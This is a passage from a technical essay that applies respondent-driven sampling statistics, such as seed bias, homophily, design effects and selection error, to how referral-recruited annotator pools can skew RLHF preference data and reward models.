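Gile and Handcock tested how well RDS removes seed bias under realistic conditions. In real recruitment, one person can recruit several others, and nobody is recruited twice. They simulated the process because they found no workable formula that captured both features.

Gile and Handcock generated 1,000 networks of 1,000 people, with an average of seven contacts each and other details modelled on a US pilot study of people who inject drugs. In each network 20% of people carried an infection, which was the figure the sample was meant to estimate. Ten first recruits, or seeds, each recruited up to two contacts, who recruited others in the same way until the sample reached 500. In one scenario all the seeds were infected, in another none were, and in a third they were chosen without regard to infection.

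They also compared two strengths of homophily, the tendency of people to know others like themselves. In the standard networks, two infected people were five times as likely to know each other as an infected and an uninfected person were. In the more clustered networks, they were 13 times as likely. Given the sizes of the groups, these settings give a $\lambda_2$ of about 0.44 and 0.71, both below the 0.8 in the running example.

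Seeds chosen without regard to infection produced no appreciable bias, but seeds taken from one group biased the estimate towards that group. This bias was larger in the more clustered networks, and larger when 20 seeds recruited for four waves than when six seeds recruited for six waves. Even with unbiased seeds, clustering multiplied the variance of the estimate by 3.5, because people who resemble their recruiter add less new information.

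All-infected seeds caused more bias than all-uninfected ones. The two-group formula suggests this is because infected seeds start 80 percentage points from the true figure of 20%, while uninfected seeds start 20 points from it, and both gaps shrink at the same rate. After four waves, about 4% of the original gap remains when $\lambda_2$ is 0.44, and about 25% when it is 0.71.

The formula is only a rough guide to these simulations, which sampled half the population. When Gile and Handcock let people join more than once, as the theory assumes, the seed bias became much larger, because without a ban on repeats, chains could keep circulating inside one group instead of being forced out.

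The same ban complicates the obvious remedy of discarding the early waves. In these simulations, leaving out the seeds and the first wave removed nearly all the bias, but also leaving out the second wave introduced bias in the opposite direction. With 20 infected seeds and very strong homophily, the seeds and first two waves could include 140 of the 200 infected people, so the later waves would contain too few infected people. A vendor that recruits from a small specialty could have the same problem.

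Nesterko and Blitzstein (2018), in *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling*, appear to disagree. They simulated samples of 300 people from eight seeds, in networks of 1,000 and 3,000 people, and concluded that seed selection "is not a major factor" compared with other departures from the assumptions.

Nesterko and Blitzstein chose seeds either uniformly at random or with probability proportional to each person's number of contacts. Both methods spread the seeds across the network rather than drawing them all from one group. Gile and Handcock also compared these two methods and found little difference between them, so the studies agree on this comparison. In Nesterko and Blitzstein's study, the choice of seeds did not change which estimator did better, the plain average or the contact-weighted one.

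The choice of seeds did change the size of the errors. In networks of 3,000 with homophily, three coupons per person and random referral, the plain average had a mean squared error of 14.5 with uniformly chosen seeds and 8.8 with seeds chosen in proportion to contacts. Referral behaviour made a bigger difference. With uniformly chosen seeds, the mean squared error was 3.1 when participants favoured people unlike themselves and 28.7 when they favoured people like themselves.

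A developer that draws its first annotators from across the target population can therefore worry less about who those annotators are and more about whom they refer. One that starts with its own contacts is closer to Gile and Handcock's one-sided scenarios. Nesterko and Blitzstein found that the plain average performed better than the contact-weighted one in every network with homophily, so weighting annotators by their number of contacts may not help.

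### Friendship and preference in referrals

In another simulation, Gile and Handcock made participants 20% more likely to recruit an infected contact than an uninfected one. This raised the estimates by about the same amount regardless of the choice of seeds.

Adding more waves does not remove this kind of bias. *Inference from Multivariate Differential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which every recruiter is $\phi$ times as likely to choose a contact with a favoured trait as one without it, and extends the model to several traits at once. The seed's influence still fades over successive waves, but the sample's composition settles at the wrong value.

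Suppose that in the running example nine in ten of each person's contacts belong to their own group, and that everyone, in both groups, favours A contacts by 20%. A member of A then refers another A with probability

$$\frac{1.2 \times 0.9}{1.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1} = 0.915$$

and a member of B refers an A with probability 0.118. The long-run share of A becomes 58% instead of 50%. If everyone were twice as likely to choose an A contact, it would be 78%. Shared preferences like this are plausible wherever a company tells its referrers what sort of person it wants.

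A preference for referring members of one's own group slows the chain down without necessarily changing where it settles, and it looks the same as homophily in the referral records. In the running example, 90% of referrals stay within the group. This could happen if 90% of people's contacts belong to their own group and people choose among them at random, if 80% do and people favour their own group by a factor of 2.25, or if contacts are evenly split between the groups and people favour their own by a factor of nine.

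*Identification of homophily and preferential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling* (Crawford, Aronow and colleagues, 2015) proves that this ambiguity is general. Ordinary RDS data show whom a participant recruited and how many people they know, but not which other people they could have recruited. Many networks fit the same data but imply different amounts of homophily and preferential recruitment. The data determine both quantities only in the unlikely case that participants have hardly any contacts beyond the people who recruited them and those they recruited.

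Crawford and colleagues showed how much this matters using an unusual study of people who inject drugs in Hartford, Connecticut. The study recruited 527 people from six seeds and asked them to name their contacts, revealing a network of 2,626 people. The team could therefore calculate the true values and compare them with what could be inferred from the referral data alone.

Participants recruited people of their own gender 0.4 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random from their available contacts. The referral data alone were consistent with anything from 19 points less often to 53 points more often. The ranges for homelessness and crack cocaine use were about as wide and also included zero.

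The two causes of similarity need different remedies. If the similarity comes from homophily, it helps to choose seeds from several parts of the population. If it comes from the referrer's preference, someone else has to choose the recruits, as in the design of Visokay and colleagues, where the researcher draws them at random from each participant's contact list.

Separating the two requires information about contacts who did not join. Reinoso and colleagues' method estimates preferences by comparing each person's recruits with the mix of contacts that person could have recruited. A recruitment company may already hold such data. Mercor, for example, could compare the people its referrers recommended with the other LinkedIn contacts those referrers uploaded, if the referrers consented. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for annotators.

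### Screening does not fade with waves

In an RDS study, anyone who belongs to the target population and brings a coupon can take part. Annotators in every wave usually have to pass a test as well. The influence of a seed in group A weakens as the chain grows, but a test that favours group A selects for it as strongly in the fifth wave as in the first.

Suppose the developer asks applicants to judge five pairs of outputs and admits those who match its answer key on at least four. All five pairs are contested in the same way as $y$ and $y'$, and the key gives the answer most of group A prefers. A member of A matches each item with probability 0.8 and a member of B with probability 0.2. If each person's answers are independent from item to item, the chances of passing are

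$$P(\text{pass} \mid A) = 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 0.8^5 \approx 0.737$$

$$P(\text{pass} \mid B) = 5 \times 0.2^4 \times 0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.007$$

About 74% of A applicants and 0.7% of B applicants pass, so an evenly split set of applicants becomes a pool that is about 99% A. With a cutoff of three out of five, the pool would still be 94% A.

The test can even affect the makeup of the pool more than the first recruits do. If nine in ten of the people referred by a member of B are also in B, about 92% of those who pass will still be in A. Most of that member's referrals would fail, so a company that looked only at successful referrals would see few of them.

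These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a person's answers are independent. Suppose instead that tastes are fixed, so that 80% of A and 20% of B would match the key on every item and the rest on none. The test then passes only those who match, and the pool is 80% A. Its group mix is more balanced than that of the 99% pool, but everyone in it prefers the answers that most of A prefers. The few members of B who passed do not have typical B tastes, so giving them more weight would not restore the missing preferences. This is selection on unmeasured traits, meaning that recruited and unrecruited people differ even within the same recorded group.

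The calculation also assumes a harsh test, because every item is contested. If the developer added 15 items on which everyone agrees with the key and set the cutoff at 75%, applicants would need 15 matches out of 20 and nobody would fail. The effect of a real test depends on how many of its items divide the groups. A developer can check this by comparing the groups' pass rates on each item. OpenAI and other developers have published their cutoffs or procedures but not these pass rates, so the size of the effect in their pools is unknown.

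### Diagnostics to run during recruitment

Gile, Johnston and Salganik developed simple plots for spotting lingering seed influence and recommend making them during recruitment. A convergence plot shows how the estimate changes as people join. The researcher leaves out the seeds and computes the estimate from the first recruit, then from the first two, and so on up to the full sample. If the line is still climbing or falling at the end, the early recruits differed from the later ones.

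Among drug users in the Dominican city of Barahona, an estimate based on the first 50 recruits would have put daily drug use at 8%, while one based on the last 50 would have put it at 67%. In the same sample, the estimate for unprotected sex was stable throughout the second half. Estimates from one sample can thus stabilize for one question and not for another, so a developer would need a separate plot of the running estimate for each kind of contested prompt. Each plot should add annotators in the order they joined and count each of them once, because otherwise the most prolific annotators would dominate the estimate.

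When there are too many plots to read, Gile and colleagues flag any trait if one of its last 50 estimates differs from the final one by more than two percentage points. They treat both numbers as adjustable. The rule is unreliable for small pools. In the running example, the expected share of A, excluding the seed, falls from about 75% after four waves to 70% after five. With 62 recruits, chance alone moves the share by about six points, so this drop could easily go unnoticed.

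A bottleneck plot shows the estimate from each seed's tree as a separate line. If the lines settle at different values, recruitment is probably staying within separate communities. In a sample of men who have sex with men in Santo Domingo, three large trees dominated, and one gave a completely different estimate of drug use from the others. The plot fails when all the seeds come from the same side of a divide, because the trees may then agree only because none has reached the other side. A pool grown from one company's own contacts could pass this check for that reason.

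A third diagnostic, the recruitment homophily ratio, divides the number of recruits who share their recruiter's trait by the number expected by chance. Rudolph, Nance and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling in seven studies of people who use drugs*, treat 1.0 as no homophily and 1.3 or more as high. In the running example, nine in ten recruits share their recruiter's group. Given the pool's make-up, about six in ten would do so by chance, so the ratio is about 1.5.

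The ratio combines friendship and preference, as Crawford and colleagues' result implies. It can also be low even when people strongly prefer their own kind. In a pool that is 99% A, nearly everyone would match their recruiter by chance, so the ratio would be close to 1 regardless of preference. A developer should therefore calculate it for applicants as well as for the people who passed the test.

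Rudolph and colleagues applied all three diagnostics to 2,842 people in seven studies in the rural United States. The studies used 562 seeds, of whom 45% recruited nobody and 8% started chains that reached five waves. The homophily ratio ranged from 1.13 to 1.55 across the studies for preferred drug and was at most 1.18 for homelessness.

Several estimates had not settled. In Illinois, the estimated homelessness rate was 40% after the first three quarters of the sample and 55% after the full sample. In Wisconsin, the estimate for recent fentanyl use levelled off at around 15% in the whole sample, but the estimates from the separate chains did not level off. In Kentucky, the fentanyl estimate settled at about 12.5% in the longest chain but was heading towards 50% in one of the others.

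The team compared the estimates with and without the seeds and did not detect seed bias. This is a weak check, because removing a seed leaves in everyone that seed recruited. The team suggests that having so many seeds may have made the initial sample diverse enough to limit the damage from short chains.

When results differ between recruitment trees, as they did in Kentucky, Gile and colleagues advise collecting more data or, if that isn't possible, reporting each tree separately. A developer could check for similar differences among annotators by comparing how those in each tree judge the same contested prompts before merging their judgments into one dataset.

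## Calculating how many independent opinions the pool contains

Developers usually describe a preference dataset by its number of comparisons, which overstates how much they can learn from it about the target population. An annotator who judges thousands of pairs applies the same tastes to all of them, and annotators who joined through friends often share those friends' tastes. People who join a pool may also have different preferences from people who don't.

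Survey statisticians measure lost precision with the design effect (DE), which is the variance of an estimate under the actual way of sampling divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size $n$. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{actual}}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{random}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DE}}$$

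With a design effect of 10, a sample of 500 people is as precise as 50 people chosen at random. The design effect depends on the question as well as the sample, so the same pool can be as precise as 50 randomly chosen people on one kind of prompt and 300 on another.

### Annotators who recruit one another

In the running example, everyone refers two people and nine in ten referrals stay within the recruiter's group, so $\lambda_2$ is 0.8. After five waves from a single seed, the pool has 63 members.

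Rohe (2017), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, derives an exact formula for the variance of an average taken over such a tree. For group A's share of the pool, with two groups of equal size, it reduces to

$$\text{DE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_2^{\,d(i,j)}$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of referrals separating persons $i$ and $j$ in the tree. Each term is the correlation between two people's groups. It is 1 for a person paired with themselves, 0.8 for a recruiter and a recruit, 0.64 for two people with the same recruiter, and about 0.11 for two people at opposite ends of the 63-person tree.

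For a tree of one seed and two recruits, the double sum has three terms of 1, four of 0.8 and two of 0.64, for a total of 7.48. Dividing by three gives a design effect of about 2.5, so the three people are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. For the whole pool of 63, the sum is about 1,122 and the design effect about 17.8, so the pool is equivalent to about 3.5 independent people for estimating the groups' shares.

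A random sample of 63 would typically miss group A's true share by about 6 percentage points, while this pool typically misses it by about 27. Rohe's formula assumes that the seed is a random draw from the network. If the vendor always starts in group A, part of this error becomes a constant bias of 21 points, but the typical error is still 27 points because the two groups are symmetric.

The loss is smaller for the vote on $y$ and $y'$, because group membership explains only part of how people vote. The variance of a single vote is 0.25, and the difference between the groups (80% against 20%) accounts for 0.09 of that, or 36%. If the remaining variation has nothing to do with who referred whom, the design effect for the vote is

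$$0.36 \times 17.8 + 0.64 \approx 7$$

and the 63 votes are worth about 9 independent ones. The typical error in the share preferring $y$ is then about 17 points, enough to move the fitted score gap from 0 to about 0.7 in either direction. If friends within a group also share tastes, the votes are worth less than 9.

Adding waves helps less than the growing head count suggests.

| People in the pool | Design effect, group shares | Worth in random people | Design effect, vote | Worth in random votes |
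|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 63 | 17.8 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| 255 | 35.1 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| 1,023 | 63.9 | 16.0 | 23.7 | 43.3 |

In most surveys the design effect stays roughly constant as the sample grows. Rohe proves that under chain referral it keeps growing whenever the average number of referrals per person, $m$, exceeds a threshold:

$$m > \frac{1}{\lambda_2^2}$$

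After $h$ waves the tree has roughly $m^h$ members, most of them in the last few waves. Two members picked at random are usually connected only through someone near the seed, about $2h$ referrals away, so their groups have a correlation of about $\lambda_2^{2h}$. The variance of the pool's average can't fall much below a level proportional to this correlation, whereas the variance of a random sample's average would fall as $1/m^h$. The ratio of the first to the second is $(m\lambda_2^2)^h$, which grows with each wave if $m\lambda_2^2$ is above the threshold of 1.

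In the running example, everyone refers two people, which is more than the threshold of $1/0.64$, or about 1.56. If only 80% of referrals stayed within the group, $\lambda_2$ would be 0.6 and the threshold would be about 2.8. The design effect would then be 6 for 63 people and 8 for 1,023, and it would level off at about 9.

Past the threshold, Rohe advises against planning a study around a single design effect and suggests calculating how many times larger the sample must be to halve the standard error. The factor is four for a random sample and eventually about 8.6 in the running example.

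Paid referral could easily pass the threshold. If each annotator brought in ten others on average, a $\lambda_2$ of 0.32 would be enough. With two equal groups, that means 66% of referrals stay within the group. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody seems to have calculated a design effect from the referral tree of a real annotator pool.

### Referral samples from real networks

Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, measured design effects by simulating referral on 85 real networks that earlier researchers had mapped. One linked 4,430 people in Colorado Springs at high risk of HIV, many of them sex workers or people who inject drugs. The other 84 were friendship networks in US middle and high schools. Goel and Salganik ran 10,000 simulations on each network. Each simulation began with ten seeds, and each participant recruited up to three contacts,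 1.5 on average, until the sample reached 500.

The simulations met the theoretical assumptions of respondent-driven sampling exactly. For instance, participants recruited at random from their contacts, and everyone invited joined. The estimates were almost unbiased, with an average error below 0.05 percentage points, but they varied widely from sample to sample. The median design effect was 5.9 in the schools and 11.0 in Colorado Springs, so a sample of 500 was typically about as precise as a simple random sample of 85 people in the schools and 45 in Colorado Springs. A review of 91 earlier field studies found that all of them had assumed a design effect below 2.5 when planning their sample sizes.

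The usual 95% confidence intervals did not reveal the problem. They should contain the true value in 95% of samples, but depending on the trait, they did so in only 42% to 65% of samples in Colorado Springs and 44% to 72% in the schools.

Rohe traces this to how the standard method resamples the data. It builds each artificial sample as a single chain in which everyone recruits exactly one person ($m = 1$), so the sample can never pass the threshold. Rohe proposes resampling along the actual referral tree instead. In simulations of intervals meant to cover the truth 90% of the time, the chain method's coverage fell as low as 10%, while the tree method's stayed above 90%. The tree method requires a record of who recruited whom and a guess at the trait that divides the network.

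Goel and Salganik's simulations allowed people to join more than once, which real studies forbid. Rohe therefore ran simulations without repeats and found a similar threshold, as long as the sample was small compared with the population. A pool that includes most of the people in a small specialty would not meet that condition. Goel and Salganik also acknowledge that school friendships may not resemble the networks researchers usually sample by referral, and the contacts of lawyers or engineers may differ from both.

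A researcher with only one sample may not be able to tell that its intervals are too narrow. The usual variance formulas assume that a recruit's trait depends only on the recruiter's trait, not on anyone earlier in the chain. In *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling*, Verdery, Mouw and colleagues (2015) found that this assumption failed in all 215 university and school networks they examined, and that the formulas understated the variance as a result. Yet most samples they drew from those networks passed a test of the assumption. The amount of homophily in a network also predicted the size of the formulas' error poorly.

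### Many comparisons from few people

Even without referral, comparisons by the same annotator are not independent. If each annotator supplies $c$ comparisons, the design effect is

$$\text{DE} = 1 + (c-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two judgments are when they come from the same annotator rather than different ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests whose prompts come from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

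For the running example, suppose that annotators judge many pairs that divide the groups as $y$ and $y'$ do, and that their answers are independent from pair to pair. Two judgments by one annotator then agree, in the sense of both siding with group A's majority or both against it, with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two judgments by different annotators, drawn at random from the population, agree half the time. The correlation is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

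$$\rho = \frac{0.68 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.36$$

A developer can estimate $\rho$ in the same way for any group of similar prompts, provided that each comparison carries its annotator's identifier.

As $c$ grows, a single annotator's judgments approach a value of $1/\rho$ independent ones, here about 2.8. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the number of correlated judgments needed to match $n_0$ independent ones:

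$$\frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1-n_0\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.36$, an annotator needs about 5 judgments to match two independent judgments and 16 to match two and a half, but cannot match three with any number of judgments.

Correlation among each annotator's comparisons compounds the effect of referral. If each of the 63 annotators in the referral tree made one comparison, the 63 comparisons would be equivalent to about 9 independent ones. If each made 1,000, the resulting 63,000 would be equivalent to about 10. If the 63 annotators had instead been recruited independently, 63,000 comparisons would be equivalent to about 175.

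Annotators rarely contribute equally. Kish's formula, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish, gives the number of equal contributors that would be equally informative. If annotator $j$ supplies $c_j$ comparisons and there are $J$ annotators, the effective number is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j c_j\big)^2}{\sum_j c_j^2} = \frac{J}{1+\text{CV}^2}$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by their mean. Statisticians also use the formula for the variance cost of survey weights.

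About 20 people supplied about 80% of the comparisons described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, or 4% each on average. The squares of those 20 shares sum to at least $20 \times 0.04^2 = 0.032$. The effective number of annotators therefore cannot exceed $1/0.032$, or about 31, even if the remaining comparisons came from thousands of different people. For Anthropic's 324 red-teamers, about 50 of whom conducted 80% of the conversations, the effective number is at most about 77.

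Combining the two formulas gives the value of a whole dataset of $n$ comparisons:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \left[\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \frac{\rho}{J_{\text{eff}}}\right]^{-1}$$

If Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons had all concerned pairs like those in the running example, they would have been equivalent to at most about 87 independent judgments. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. Under the same assumption, those would be equivalent to up to about 9,700 independent judgments, depending on how evenly the annotators shared the work. The second dataset is 1.4 times as large as the first but could contain more than 100 times as many independent judgments on this kind of question.

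These figures use the running example's correlation, and real values would vary by prompt type. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation in RLHF annotation. They also suggest that annotators who work under the same stressful conditions may shift their judgments in the same direction. This would correlate errors across annotators and, if the shift lasted, would also change the average. They propose ways to test this hypothesis but have not yet done so.

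In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen to go with sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 22.1% of the total variation in ratings, while differences between models accounted for 0.7%. The same model could rank first or last depending on which annotator the researchers left out. They concluded that adding annotators would make the ranking more reliable, but collecting more data from the same three would not.

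Preference data may be affected less than these ratings. Some annotators give high marks to everything, which adds to the differences between annotators in ratings but cancels out when each annotator picks the better of two outputs. The study also measured how much annotators' reactions differed from item to item. This interaction, which does carry over to comparisons, accounted for 22.9% of the variation once differences between models were set aside.

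Researchers still use small groups of annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on tens of millions of pairs, most of them curated by an automated process. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. If their judgments were correlated as in the running example, they would be equivalent to fewer than 56 independent judgments, however many pairs the annotators checked.

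A reward model trained on 290,000 of the curated pairs nevertheless outscored the best earlier open reward model, which was much larger. A few careful annotators can be enough when one output is clearly better, because annotators mostly agree on such pairs. Such benchmark results don't show whose tastes the model learned on contested pairs.

### Selection related to the answer

So far the calculations have mostly concerned scatter. A pool can also miss the target because people's chance of joining it is related to what they prefer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the resulting error. If $\bar z_n$ is the average answer in a sample of $n$ people and $\bar z_N$ the average in the whole population of $N$, then

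$$\bar z_n - \bar z_N = \rho_{R,z} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_z$$

The first factor, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the sample includes them. It is different from the intraclass correlation $\rho$. The middle factor depends on the fraction of the population in the sample. The last factor, $\sigma_z$, is the standard deviation of answers in the population. An average is harder to estimate when people differ more. The identity is a rearrangement of the definition of an average, so it holds for any sample, however the researcher obtained it.

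In a simple random sample, the data defect correlation differs from zero only by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which cancels the effect of the population's size on the error. When people select themselves, the correlation need not shrink as the population grows, so the error can be much larger than that of a random sample of the same size.

Meng's main example is a survey before the 2016 US presidential election. The data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and saying so in the survey. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

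In the running example, the target population is 100 million and the pool has 1,000 annotators, 90% of them from group A. The share preferring $y$ is 74% in the pool and 50% in the population. Solving Meng's identity for the correlation gives about 0.0015, which would ordinarily be considered negligible but here produces an error of 24 percentage points.

Meng points out that researchers can't estimate this correlation from the sample alone, because it has no data on the people who stayed out. They need an outside figure for the true average. Election results provide one, but there is usually no comparable figure for people's preferences between two chatbot answers.

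*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with another such figure, the official count of US adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose.

| Survey | Typical sample | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
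| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's weekly sample of 250,000 was as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. This comparison counts bias as well as variance, unlike Kish's effective sample size. The survey's margin of error was too small to see on a graph. The Axios-Ipsos intervals were much wider and contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

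Recruitment explains more of the difference than weighting does. Facebook drew its sample from its active users and did not weight by education or race, so people without a college degree remained heavily under-represented. But the Census Bureau weighted by both, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The wave's overestimate rose by one point, to about two points, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a national list of addresses and gave internet access to members who lacked it.

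Small samples can be inaccurate too. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that the team checked also missed the official figure. The official counts contained errors, but the conclusions held when the team allowed for errors of 5% or 10% in those counts.

A biased sample can get even comparisons wrong, because the bias does not always cancel out. Both large vaccine surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising, and in March their rankings of the states barely agreed with the official ones. A reward model learns from differences between outputs, and those differences are also wrong if one group is over-represented and prefers one of the outputs more often than others do.

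The Indian vaccination surveys fit the same pattern. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the middle factor in Meng's identity had a median of 224 for the larger survey and 588 for the smaller one. On quantity alone, the larger survey should have had less than half the smaller one's error. Its average error was instead more than twice as large, so its data defect correlation must have been roughly seven times as large.

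### Narrower intervals around the wrong answer

Suppose a developer keeps buying comparisons of $y$ and $y'$ through a channel whose annotators are 90% group A. To make the extra data as informative as possible, assume that every comparison comes from a new annotator and that none of the annotators know one another.

| Comparisons | Reported 95% interval for the share preferring $y$ | Random sample with the same typical error |
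|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.4% to 82.6% | 4.2 people |
| 1,000 | 71.3% to 76.7% | 4.3 people |
| 10,000 | 73.1% to 74.9% | 4.3 people |
| 100,000 | 73.7% to 74.3% | 4.3 people |

The true share is 50%, and every interval excludes it. The intervals narrow as the sample grows because the standard formula divides by $\sqrt{n}$. The formula measures only how much the result would vary if the developer recruited again through the same channel, so it leaves out the 24-point bias. In *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog discussion of the US vaccine study, a commenter likewise says that the error bars cover sampling error when they should cover total error.

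Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same annotators has the same limitation. In such a test, Anthropic's researchers found that their helpfulness model's scores closely predicted how often crowdworkers would prefer one response to another. They added that the predictions would hold for other people only if the crowdworkers represented them well.

Developers can correct the width of their intervals by resampling whole annotators, or whole referral trees, instead of individual comparisons. If 40 annotators had supplied equal shares of the 100,000 comparisons, the last interval would widen to about 68% to 80%. This would better reflect the uncertainty from sampling only 40 people, but the interval would still be centred on 74%.

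## Testing whether the pool's composition shows in the reward model

A skewed annotator pool produces a skewed reward model only if the groups in it disagree about the outputs and if training passes that disagreement on to the model. A developer can test for this by training reward models on different annotators and comparing their scores. Few researchers have run the full test. Most published evidence comes from partial versions or from audits of finished reward models, and some of it suggests annotators' recorded traits matter less than the running example assumes.

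### The matched-model test

The developer trains two reward models that differ only in who supplied the annotations, such as group A for one and group B for the other. Both groups judge the same pairs of outputs to the same prompts, and the number of annotators, number of comparisons, pretrained model and training settings also match. Both models then score pairs held out of training, and an independent sample of the target population judges those pairs too. If the pool grew by referral, the developer can compare branches of the referral tree instead, without having to guess which traits matter.

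The Bradley–Terry formula turns each score gap into a predicted share of people who prefer $y$. In the running example, the predictions would be as follows.

| Annotators used for training | Predicted share preferring $y$ | Share in the independent sample |
|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 80% | 50% |
| Group B only | 20% | 50% |
| The actual pool, 90% group A | 74% | 50% |

The 60-point difference between the first two models means the annotators' group affects what a reward model learns. The 24-point error in the last row is the one the developer has to correct.

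Models trained on any two sets of people will differ somewhat, so the test needs a control in which the developer divides the same annotators at random. Suppose 20 annotators from each group vote once on $y$ and $y'$. Random halves of these 40 people would typically differ by about 16 points, far less than the 60 points between the groups. With five annotators from each group, random halves would typically differ by about 33 points, so the group difference would be much less convincing.

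The independent sample has to come through a different recruitment channel, or it may share the pool's skew. It also has to be large enough, because when only ten people judge a contested pair, the observed share is typically off by about 16 points. The developer can reduce this error by grouping pairs with similar predictions. With a thousand judgments spread over 100 such pairs, the group's average share would typically be off by about 1.6 points if each judgment came from a different person.

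Two models can also differ for incidental reasons. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) warns that different training data can change a model by different amounts even when the number of training steps is the same. Length is another complication. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, preference-tuned models wrote first replies 71 characters longer than those of untuned models. People preferred the tuned models, but by much less once the analysis controlled for length. If group A simply likes longer answers, that is a real effect of composition, but the developer should know that length explains it. Held-out pairs of equal length would help show whether it does.

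### Calibration and accuracy

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. A skew can leave accuracy unchanged, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores.

On another pair, 80% of group A and 30% of group B prefer $y$. Support for $y$ is 55% in the population and 75% in a pool that is 90% group A. A reward model fitted to the pool therefore overstates support by 20 points. It still picks the same winner as a model fitted to the population, so correcting the error completely would not change its accuracy on this pair.

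Accuracy can exaggerate errors too. If 49% of the population prefers an output and the model predicts 52%, the pair counts as entirely wrong although the prediction is only three percentage points off.

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted shares match the observed ones, so that among pairs with a prediction of 70%, about 70% of people's judgments favour the output with the higher score. Miscalibration raises the average log loss, which the developer already uses in training. On the pair with a 55–45 split, the loss is 0.78 for the pool's model and 0.69 for a model that predicts the correct share. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would also have a loss of about 0.69, so it would do better on this pair than the pool's model.

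Poor calibration does not prove that the pool is skewed, because a reward model can be overconfident for other reasons, such as overfitting. Overconfidence stretches every score gap, whichever group likes the output. A skew towards group A moves predictions in one direction. To separate the two, the developer can label the outputs in each of $K$ held-out pairs so that $y_k$ is the one group A likes better, and then compute

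$$\text{tilt towards A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat p_k - s_k\big)$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the predicted share preferring $y_k$ and $s_k$ is the share in the independent sample. Overconfidence tends to cancel out of this average if the population sides with group A on about as many pairs as it sides against it.

The developer should also check calibration separately for each kind of prompt. If a model predicts 74% for two equal-sized sets of pairs whose true shares are 50% and 98%, the errors cancel and the model looks perfectly calibrated overall.

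### Models trained on separate groups

The closest published experiment is by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's replies to prompts about gender, on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies each person rated came from the same set of 1,761 prompt–reply pairs. The team then trained a separate model on each group's ratings to compare women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven pretrained models.

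Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. The effects were limited to the quality being rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not detectably change emotional awareness.

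Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Using the majority vote for each reply instead of all the individual ratings made that reduction 0.084 smaller. In this experiment, the method of combining disagreements therefore mattered more than whether women or men supplied the ratings.

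The experiment differs from the matched-model test in several ways. Ali and colleagues used DPO, so they tested finished language models rather than reward models. Each participant rated only five pairs, so the groups need not have rated the same pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs in place of an independent human sample. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the way it scores emotional awareness may be closer to one group's judgments than another's. The seven pretrained models were all trained on ratings from the same participants. Their agreement suggests that the result does not depend on the choice of model, but it is weak evidence about whether other participants would have produced the same differences.

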